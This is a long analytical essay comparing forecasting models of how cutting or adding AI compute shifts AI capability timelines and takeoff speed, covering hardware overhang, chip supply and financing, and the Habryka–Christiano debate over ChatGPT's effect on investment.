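AI time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over those years, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that this growth drove the increase in time horizons.

Their derivation starts with two assumptions. Time horizon depends only on effective training compute, and algorithms improve faster when developers use more compute for experiments, but more slowly as good ideas get harder to find:

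growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is experiment compute, *λ* measures the returns to more experiments and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder. If *E* grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at the point where the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast. Algorithms then grow *λ*/*β* times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute,

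growth of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

where *γ* is the percentage by which time horizon rises for each 1% of extra effective compute. Both trends were steady from 2019 to 2025, so *γ* must have been steady too. As long as it stays that way, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that *γ* is about 0.45, and an earlier estimate of *λ*/*β* for OpenAI is about 0.95. With the same algorithms, ten times as much training compute therefore makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If experiment compute also rises tenfold, the time horizon eventually becomes nearly eight times as long.

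Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *γ* is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, since the models in each family share the same algorithms. A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The trend flattened a little at the top, and they don't consider the evidence decisive. They also inferred the time horizon for most of the points from other benchmarks instead of measuring it on METR's tasks.

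The most important assumption for this tradeoff is that research labor, human or AI, never limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only takeoff, because under it a million AI researchers would add nothing without more compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their forecasts as valid only until such a takeoff begins. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If compute growth halves while staff keeps growing at its old rate, time horizons grow about 45% more slowly instead of 50%.

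They then applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth continues at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under that forecast, the model predicts a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. For example, if the growth rate halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives one year late, and one due in 2032 arrives four years late.

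The flattening at the top of the fit could make these delays much longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let *γ* fall as compute rises, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

The delay from withholding an order of magnitude (OOM) of compute depends on how fast compute was growing. OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons, which at a seven-month doubling time is 0.5 OOM a year. Permanently withholding one OOM therefore delays every later milestone by about two years. Roughly half of that delay comes immediately, from smaller training runs. The rest builds up as developers run fewer experiments and miss algorithms they would otherwise have found.

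### METR's faster trend

Time horizons now grow about twice as fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. The best public models reach 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. If horizons keep doubling at that pace, a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) would arrive in less than ten months, around September 2027. The slowdown in OpenAI's forecast would start too late to delay it.

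The doubling time of METR's time horizons looks reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that is only about four months of progress.

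The acceleration is harder to explain with compute alone, because the growth rate of compute should then have roughly doubled too. The post *METR Time Horizons* instead points to reinforcement learning, which took up a small part of compute spending and could therefore grow much faster than the total. The post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

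Another possible cause is AI doing research. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which they now have. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speedup. Outsiders can't check much of this assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

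If METR is right, extra research labor has already sped up progress a good deal, which Whitfill and colleagues assumed was impossible. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but that a bottleneck could still appear later. Withholding compute could still slow progress, since AIs doing research run on the same chips as the experiments.

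At the new pace, one OOM of compute corresponds to about one year of progress instead of two, if time horizons still respond to compute as strongly as before. That assumption is very uncertain because the estimate of *γ* comes from models trained before reinforcement learning became important.

### GATE and investors who look ahead

Whitfill and colleagues take the path of compute as given, whereas in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, investment depends on what AI is expected to earn. The model's planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, hardware and software research, and other capital. The planner knows how much automation each investment will bring and chooses the split that maximizes total consumption over time, with later consumption discounted.

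Investment raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks. The economy then grows, and some of the extra output pays for more compute. Adjustment costs slow this process by making it expensive to expand chip production and other capital quickly. The tasks that AI can't yet do also slow it by holding back the rest of the economy.

With its median parameters, GATE gives AGI in 2034. This date doesn't convert easily into years of delay per halving of compute growth, because compute growth is an output of the model, not an input. A user can raise the adjustment costs or lower the limits on hardware efficiency, but the planner then responds, for instance by moving money from chips to software research. If the time to AGI were inversely proportional to compute growth, halving that growth from 2025 would add nine years to the nine remaining, but the planner's response should shorten that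 delay.

Foresight also affects how much room for growth remains when takeoff starts. A planner who knows that AI will be extremely valuable and that rapid expansion is expensive starts building well in advance. This leaves less room for rapid growth during takeoff, so *f*, the share of the spare room that developers would otherwise have used during takeoff, is low. Extra spending today would then mostly make AGI arrive sooner.

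Real investors don't have this foresight, and GATE has two optional parts that allow for that. One makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation needs and lets them learn over time. The other makes the planner ignore some of the benefits of research to the rest of society. Both reduce early investment. If investors then learn halfway through takeoff that AI really can do most work, they have a reason to spend much more and plenty of room to do so. In that case, early scaling could smooth takeoff a lot more.

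GATE is the only one of the three models that covers the whole economy, so it can estimate peak GDP growth as well as arrival dates. But it leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI, and it assumes algorithmic progress is equally useful at every scale. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the assumption about algorithms is wrong, and that a cut in compute would also make some algorithms less useful.

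### The AI Futures Model with compute withheld

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, covers both arrival and takeoff. It divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches a milestone called Automated Coder, when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI. In the second, AI learns research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, and eventually makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself up to superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

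The original version extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies.

Compute matters for both training and experiments. In the model, ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times as much coding labor only doubles it. However much coding AI does, that alone can't raise research effort more than 15-fold. Labor therefore helps, unlike in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, but compute remains the more important constraint.

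With one set of parameters used by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, an Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence 1.3 years later. The group then tried two versions in which compute stops growing altogether:

| Compute growth | Automated Coder | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
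| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

Stopping two years earlier makes the delay to an Automated Coder about nine times as long. When growth stops, developers keep the chips they have, so research continues at nearly its old pace at first, then falls further behind what it would have been. If the milestone is only a year away, most of the necessary compute is already in place.

By default, experiment compute grows about threefold a year, slowing to about twofold by 2030. If training compute grows similarly, the first stop leaves compute roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude lower than it would otherwise have been when an Automated Coder would have arrived, and the second leaves it about 0.4 lower. The delay is therefore about seven years per order of magnitude for the first stop and two and a half years for the second.

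In both runs, less compute makes the timeline longer and takeoff slower. If compute keeps growing after 2029 instead of stopping, an Automated Coder arrives a year sooner and takeoff is 2.7 years shorter, which would make *r* −2.7. This comparison doesn't fairly test early scaling, because compute also keeps growing during takeoff, which early scaling is supposed to prevent. A fair test would move an OOM of growth from takeoff to the years before it and keep the total the same.

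A modified version of the model gives the effect of having ten times less compute during takeoff. Both paths freeze compute at the same milestone, one at the full level and one at a tenth of it. The path with less compute takes about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If *h* is the factor by which research effort falls, then approximately

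slowdown = (*h* × 10^*β*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

where *β* again measures how quickly ideas get harder. For instance, if *β* is one and research effort falls 3.6-fold, the slowdown is the square root of 36, or six. It is less than tenfold because the slower project has more time to improve its software before it reaches each level of capability. A stretch of takeoff that would have lasted a year with full compute lasts six, which is a delay of five years for one OOM.

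This is a large smoothing effect, but developers get it only by leaving compute unused during takeoff.

The group's latest proposal would shift compute away from capabilities research instead of stopping compute growth. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that, from January 2027, a company could use at most 15% of its compute to make AI more capable. The rest could go to customers or safety research. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so the cap would cut that compute by about 0.6 OOM. A one-year delay therefore works out to about 1.6 years per OOM.

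An alternative to capping AI R&D compute is to restrict AI labor by letting developers use only older models for research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer the cap because it slows progress immediately, but they think doing both would be best.

The model's dates have moved a lot recently, which makes any of these delays less certain. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) cut their estimates of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) take to imply that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. That outcome had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version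 of their model. They now think AI will probably make human researchers obsolete in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

If they are right, stopping compute growth in January 2027 would now have an effect closer to the second run than the first, delaying an Automated Coder by about a year or less instead of nine years. The delay also depends on what limits research. ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff: Complex Tasks and Pacing* uses a similar model with the same kind of fixed path for compute, but has AI improve more slowly at judging whether a result will hold up in practice. That change alone moves the arrival of AI better than top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, which is more than Larsen and Dean's cap causes.

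### Years of delay for each OOM

The results are easier to compare in one table, although their endpoints differ:

| Estimate | What it delays | Delay per OOM withheld | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2019–2025 pace | Any time horizon | About 2 years | None, since the model excludes a software-only takeoff |
| The same, at METR's 2026 pace | Any time horizon | About 1 year | None, as above |
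| AI Futures Model, growth stops in 2027 | Automated Coder | About 7 years | From 1.3 years to well over 5 |
| AI Futures Model, growth stops in 2029 | Automated Coder | About 2.5 years | From 1.3 years to 4 |
| Larsen and Dean, 15% cap from 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1.6 years | Covers only its start |

The estimates range from one to two and a half years, excluding the run that stops compute growth three years before an Automated Coder. This is close to the earlier simple calculation, in which an OOM corresponded to two and a half years at Davidson's original growth rate and eleven months at the 2024 rate. The excluded run gives a higher estimate because software has to produce a lot of progress without any new compute.

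The simplest estimate comes from the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which halving compute growth doubles the remaining time. The two runs of the AI Futures Model can't provide this figure because they stop compute growth completely, which slows research that depends partly on compute much more than halving growth does.

### Why extra spending is not a slowdown in reverse

Halving the growth rate of compute delays AGI by more than doubling it brings AGI forward, even in a model where progress is strictly proportional to compute growth. If AGI is four years away, halving the rate delays it by four years, but doubling the rate brings it forward by only two. The delay estimates above therefore don't imply that an extra OOM would bring AGI forward by one to two and a half years.

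Bottlenecks make the difference larger. If labor and compute have equal weights in the production function from the previous section and *ρ* is −0.4, a tenfold cut in experiment compute makes algorithmic progress about four times slower. A tenfold increase makes it only 2.5 times faster, because researchers then become the scarce input.

Developers also have less room to add compute than to cut it. If a company already uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, using all of it would add less than 0.2 OOM. At their implied rate of 1.6 years per OOM, that would bring the intelligence explosion forward by less than four months, whereas the cap delays it by a year.

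Anything beyond that requires new chips and buildings. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory can spend up to $30 million on rented chips almost immediately, but that a $3 billion data center takes one to two years, one costing $10–30 billion takes two to three, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. A cap can take effect next month, whereas a $10 billion data center ordered in December 2026 opens in late 2028 at the earliest. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, takeoff will be well under way by then, so the extra compute would hardly bring its start forward and would probably make the later part faster.

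## How much hardware room is left to use up

A large data center ordered today won't open before late 2028, so a developer that wants a much bigger training run sooner must use chips that already exist or are on their way. The room for early scaling, or for a late sprint, is therefore the gap between the world's supply of AI chips and the number the largest training run uses.

### One run's share of the world's chips

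Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the supply in H100 equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. New chips take time to install, so perhaps 16 million were running, assuming installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

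The stock roughly tripled during 2025. Epoch AI reported in October that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate holds through 2026, chipmakers will have sold about 53 million H100 equivalents by the end of December, and about 42 million will be running.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, puts the largest of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If each H100 performs 10^15 operations per second and training uses 30% of that, a 100-day run of this size needs about 500,000 H100 equivalents. The same calculation gives 190,000 for Grok 4, close to the 200,000 that xAI had at its Colossus site in early 2025. The 500,000 H100 equivalents are about 3% of the chips running at the start of 2026 and just over 1%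 of those running now.

The table shows how much larger a 100-day run could be today. The figure for OpenAI assumes that its computing capacity quadrupled again in 2026.

| Chips in the run | H100 equivalents | Size compared with the largest 2026 run |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 2026 run | 0.5 million | 1× |
| All chips at the largest single site | 1.1 million | 2× |
| All chips that OpenAI uses | 7 million | 14× |
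| 30% of the world's running chips | 12.6 million | 25× |
| All of the world's running chips | 42 million | 84× |

Davidson thought one training run could realistically use 30% of the world's capacity for a few months. By that standard, about 1.4 orders of magnitude of room remain, which is within the 1 to 2 he expected to be left in 2030.

This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Many developers now train with less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles what each chip can do. If the 2026 run used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, it needed only 250,000 chips, and the room is 0.3 OOM larger. But a bigger run may already be under way. Any run more than about twice the size of this year's largest would also have to link several sites, which is harder than training in one place.

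### Taking chips from other work

Hardly any of these chips are idle. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) described developers rationing compute in April. OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free up chips, and Anthropic began metering usage at peak hours. Short-term rental prices were more than 40% above their February low, according to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*. So a much larger run would have to displace something else, usually experiments or paying customers.

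Companies can quickly move compute they already have from one use to another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Google as a whole had about 4 million running, so it could have more than doubled DeepMind's compute without buying more chips. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and most of its research compute went to experiments in 2024.

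Competitors can also rent chips from each other. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Such capacity has become expensive. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter helped turn the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

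A late sprint is therefore physically possible within months for anyone willing to give up the revenue. That affects *f*, the fraction of the room that developers would otherwise use during takeoff. While customers pay well for AI, companies have good reason to keep most chips serving them. The room then stays unused until a company or a government decides that one giant run is worth more.

### Why the next increase takes longer

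Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that using up this room early would slow later growth. If laboratories bought all the available chips at once, they could train bigger models the next year. They would then have to wait for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make more chips before the next increase, and for new chip factories before the one after that, so each increase would come more slowly than the last.

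Epoch AI estimated the delays in 2025:

| What a developer has to do | Investment | Typical delay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none | Google Cloud takes some reservations six hours ahead |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year | Meta added 10,000 chips in six months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years | xAI built Colossus in only 122 days |
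| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Crusoe planned two years for a 1.2-gigawatt campus |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | The equipment alone takes 12–18 months to arrive |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | TSMC expected construction in Arizona to take about 3 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the delay. Epoch AI calculated that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend at the time implied.

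Current numbers illustrate how abrupt the slowdown in Christiano's argument could be. Suppose one developer raised its largest run from just over 1% of the world's running chips to 30% within a year. The run would grow by about 1.8 OOMs, with 1.4 from the larger share and about 0.4 from growth in the stock of chips. After that, it could grow by only the 0.4 OOM a year that new chips provide.

Leading labs are moving in this direction much more gradually. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of running AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. Their growth would then have to slow to the world's rate unless chip production sped up.

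Christiano's argument is about buying chips that already exist. He judged that making more or better chips would instead speed up later progress.

### Orders that pay for new supply

Critics of the overhang argument say that this distinction doesn't hold in practice, because chipmakers, builders and power companies expand when they see more demand. They argue that buying more chips now would therefore increase the supply later.

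The clearest evidence comes from 2023, when the capacity that chipmakers added each quarter grew about sixfold in a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. It has grown 2.5-fold a year since. If it had grown only 2.5-fold in 2023 too, later additions would have been about 2.4 times smaller. Today's stock would be smaller by about the same factor, because nearly all of it was added after the surge. Some of that demand would probably have come a few years later anyway, so 2.4 is a high estimate of the lasting effect.

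Supply has also grown faster than informed observers expected. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, 1.35-fold from better chips and 1.65-fold from more chips. The stock tripled that year. If chips improved at the forecast rate, the number of chips must have more than doubled.

Developers now sign contracts for capacity many years ahead. In a filing from early November, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in AI commitments, of which $213.8 billion comes with conditions or termination rights (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). A draft prospectus in September put planned spending with six partners at $518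 billion or more over a decade (KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*), though that total and the November one may not cover the same contracts.

Most of this money is for capacity that Anthropic does not yet have. By the end of June, the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). It had spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year.

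Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how such promises become data centers. Anthropic announced a $50 billion program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders then committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Other lenders provided about $15.2 billion for five data centers before construction began, because a tenant had already promised to pay rent. Google and the chip supplier Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses if the tenants stopped paying.

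Broadcom and its partners want to use the same method for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 chips, 20 gigawatts would run about 18 million H100 equivalents, nearly as many as chipmakers had sold in total by the end of 2025. With newer chips, it would run considerably more.

Money also seems to shorten some delays. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data center to open in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now projects that the site will have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, more than three times as many as the largest site has today.

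### Where demand can't raise supply quickly

But an order placed now may add little to the stock for some time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the limits on AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit. When either is scarce, an extra order mostly affects who gets the chips and at what price. Memory makers can shift production from phones and computers to AI chips, but they need new factories to expand much further.

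Expanding the power supply involves similar delays. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the world's AI compute at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the demand of New York state. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Reopening a closed plant is quicker, and demand for AI has led one owner to do this with a reactor at Three Mile Island, but few closed plants are available.

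The effect of orders on the later hardware stock therefore depends on when takeoff starts. If it starts in 2028, orders placed today can add some packaging capacity, data centers and factory upgrades in time, but not a new chip factory. If it starts in 2032, they can add all of these. The critics' objection applies much more strongly to spending in 2023, which has had three years to enlarge supply, than to an extra order now followed by an early takeoff.

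Money is also getting tighter. Annual investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion, or almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once the leading labs use most of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require investment to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

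Even Anthropic's contracts don't guarantee growth at the current rate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and had reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter. At that pace, Anthropic would spend about $87 billion over the next 12 months and $350 billion over the 12 after that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), citing an updated filing, puts the contracted amounts at $70.7 billion in the first 12 months and then an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic can sign more contracts, but the existing ones cover only about four-fifths of the first year's spending at that pace and a third of the second year's.

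If total investment in AI chips stayed at its 2026 level while chips delivered 30% more computing power per dollar each year, the stock of computing power would grow by about 80% in 2027, 60% in 2028 and 50% in 2029. In 2025, the stock tripled. So Christiano could be right that later increases come more slowly, even though today's orders do enlarge the supply.

### Room to enlarge one run

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Over four years at these rates, the largest run grows 625-fold and total capacity about 120-fold, so the run's share of capacity rises about fivefold. This reduces the remaining hardware room by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, while the largest run grows by 2.8. The other 2.1 orders of magnitude, three-quarters of the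 growth, come from having more chips.

At that rate the remaining 1.4 OOMs would last nearly eight years. If takeoff starts in the next two or three years, developers will enter it with about one OOM still unused, unless they move chips from other work into training. Ordinary commercial scaling uses up the room too slowly to prevent a late sprint.

Even with the critics' objection, moving chips into training early would still reduce the room. Suppose it makes the largest run ten times as big, and the orders that go with it make the world's stock *b* times as large by takeoff as it would otherwise have been:

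room removed, in OOMs = 1 − log₁₀ *b*

If new supply doubles the hardware stock (*b* = 2), early scaling removes 0.7 OOM of hardware room. If *b* is 2.4, the estimate for the 2023 surge, it removes about 0.6 OOM. New supply would cancel the whole reduction only if it made the stock ten times as large, which seems very unlikely for orders placed within a few years of takeoff.

But if extra spending enlarges the hardware stock and the largest training run equally, it uses up none of the room. The developer gets AGI sooner and can still scale up just as far during takeoff.

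### Chips to run copies

Early scaling does not reduce the second kind of overhang, the chips available for running copies of a finished system. If a developer's orders make the world's stock of chips *b* times as large, *b* times as many copies can run.

Suppose, as in the first section's illustration, that each copy needs 10^15 operations per second. At 30% utilization, the 500,000 chips behind this year's largest training run could already run 150,000 copies, and all the world's running chips could run about 13 million. Developers can also use this capacity more easily than they can enlarge a training run, because separate copies don't need fast connections between sites. They could switch a data center from serving customers to running AI researchers within days.

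Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, after allowing for memory and communication between chips, while raw compute rose 2.6-fold. This makes a shortage of fast memory less likely to limit the number of copies.

Some of this buildup will outlast the chips. Anthropic leases its chips for about five years, but some of its power contracts run for 20. When better chips arrive, developers can install them in buildings that already have power, without waiting years for a new site. Today's spending on power and buildings could therefore make it easier to add AI researchers quickly during takeoff, even if the current chips are obsolete by then.

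## How demonstrations and competitors add to the timeline cost

A larger training run brings AGI closer directly, because it produces a more capable system sooner. It can also do so indirectly, because impressive results attract money, push competitors to move faster, and persuade people to start AI companies or careers. The direct effect follows fairly simply from the orders of magnitude the run adds, but the indirect effects depend on how investors, executives and researchers react.

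The indirect effects also overlap. If Google responds to a rival's model by ordering more chips, the order counts as both a competitor speeding up and extra investment. Adding separate estimates for the two would include it twice.

### Habryka and Christiano on ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In early 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Paul Christiano tried to estimate how much it had sped up AGI. They argued in the comments on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which defended his earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly.

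Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought a similar chatbot trained without RLHF would have done about as well. He argued that language models were already much better than most people realized, and that OpenAI had made one available through a free, simple chat interface. He thought people would have noticed this soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He therefore thought it more reasonable to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

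Habryka then explained how he got the $10 billion figure. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, most of it inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought this total varied by about 50% depending on the year, and that half of the variation depended on how well AI products did. On those assumptions, $50–125 billion of investment depended on AI products, and ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of that to reach $10 billion.

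Christiano hadn't realized that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. He was probably happy to accept a 2–5% increase, and guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks.

Habryka's own estimate was 8–16 weeks. He thought much of the $10 billion would go directly towards AGI, so he counted each dollar as three to five times as important as other AI investment. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

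The formula for a one-off gain gives similar numbers. If effective compute rises by the same percentage as investment, then at 0.4 OOM a year, a 2–5% increase in investment brings later milestones forward by one to three weeks. Multiplying the $10 billion by three to five makes it equal to 6–25% of total investment, which brings the milestones forward by about 3 to 13 weeks. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how much of the money was aimed at AGI.

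Another participant thought Habryka's total was too high because large companies can't hire and build that quickly, and expected the major companies to invest about $50 billion combined in 2023. Adding $10 billion to that total would be a 20% increase.

### Effects that add up to more than the total

Christiano mainly objected that, by Habryka's reasoning, the total credit assigned would be far too large. One could make a similar case for OpenAI's existence, Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising success of Transformers, or the release of GPT-3. Christiano wrote that all these causes together should explain 100% of the variance in AI investment, "not 100000%".

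He later added a correction in Habryka's favor. The variances of independent causes add up to the total, but the sizes of their effects need not. Suppose 100 independent events each raise or lower investment by $10 billion. The sizes of their effects add up to $1 trillion, but many of the effects cancel out, so the standard deviation of total investment is only $100 billion:

total variance = 100 × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)²

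Each event moves investment by a tenth of the standard deviation but explains only 1% of the variance. If Habryka's $50–125 billion is also a standard deviation, a $10 billion effect is 8–20% of it but explains only 0.6–4% of the variance. So listing other important causes neither rules out a $10 billion effect nor supports one.

Another commenter pointed out that the individual effects of several causes can also add up to more than their combined effect when the causes depend on each other. For example, if neither of two founders would have started a company alone, each is responsible for the whole company.

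When one cause could have replaced another, their separate effects can add up to less than their combined effect. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush of investment, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by 15 weeks and can't have brought AGI forward by much more. Habryka's upper estimate of 16 weeks is about as high as this allows, and would mean that nearly all progress towards AGI depended on the rush.

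### Capital spending before and after ChatGPT

Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, have paid for much of the AI build-out. The table shows their capital spending from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The last column shows what spending would be if it had kept growing at 28% a year, the average rate from 2020 to 2022.

| Year | Capital spending | Change from previous year | Earlier trend continued |
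|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% | |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | $204 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | $261 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | $334 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% | $427 billion |

Spending fell slightly in the first full year after ChatGPT and didn't pass its earlier trend until 2025. A $10 billion effect in 2023 would be impossible to see in these figures, because spending had risen by about $30 billion in each of the previous two years.

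The companies' purchases of AI chips surged in 2023 while their total spending stayed flat, so the chips probably took money from other projects. This supports Habryka's view that the money ChatGPT attracted was unusually relevant to AGI. But Nvidia's H100 was also new, and Epoch AI describes it as leading the surge. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the H100 arrived within a few months of each other, so yearly data can't separate their effects.

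The surge allows a rough check on the two estimates. If it left the world with 2.4 times as many AI chips as it otherwise would have had, it added 0.38 OOM. At the 2024 growth rate of 1.1 OOMs a year, that brings later milestones forward by 18 weeks. ChatGPT would then have caused about 45–90% of the surge under Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks, and about 5–20% under Christiano's estimate of 1–4 weeks. The more of the surge GPT-4 and the H100 would have caused without ChatGPT, the more plausible Christiano's range looks.

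This check leaves out faster growth in later years. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had grown 70% a year since early 2023, and *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that spending was still on that trend. Going from the earlier trend of 28% a year to 70% adds 0.12 orders of magnitude (OOM) of growth per year. But 2023 was a weak year, which makes later growth look faster. Vanguard's figures show growth of 49% a year when measured from 2022, which makes the increase over the earlier trend only about half as large.

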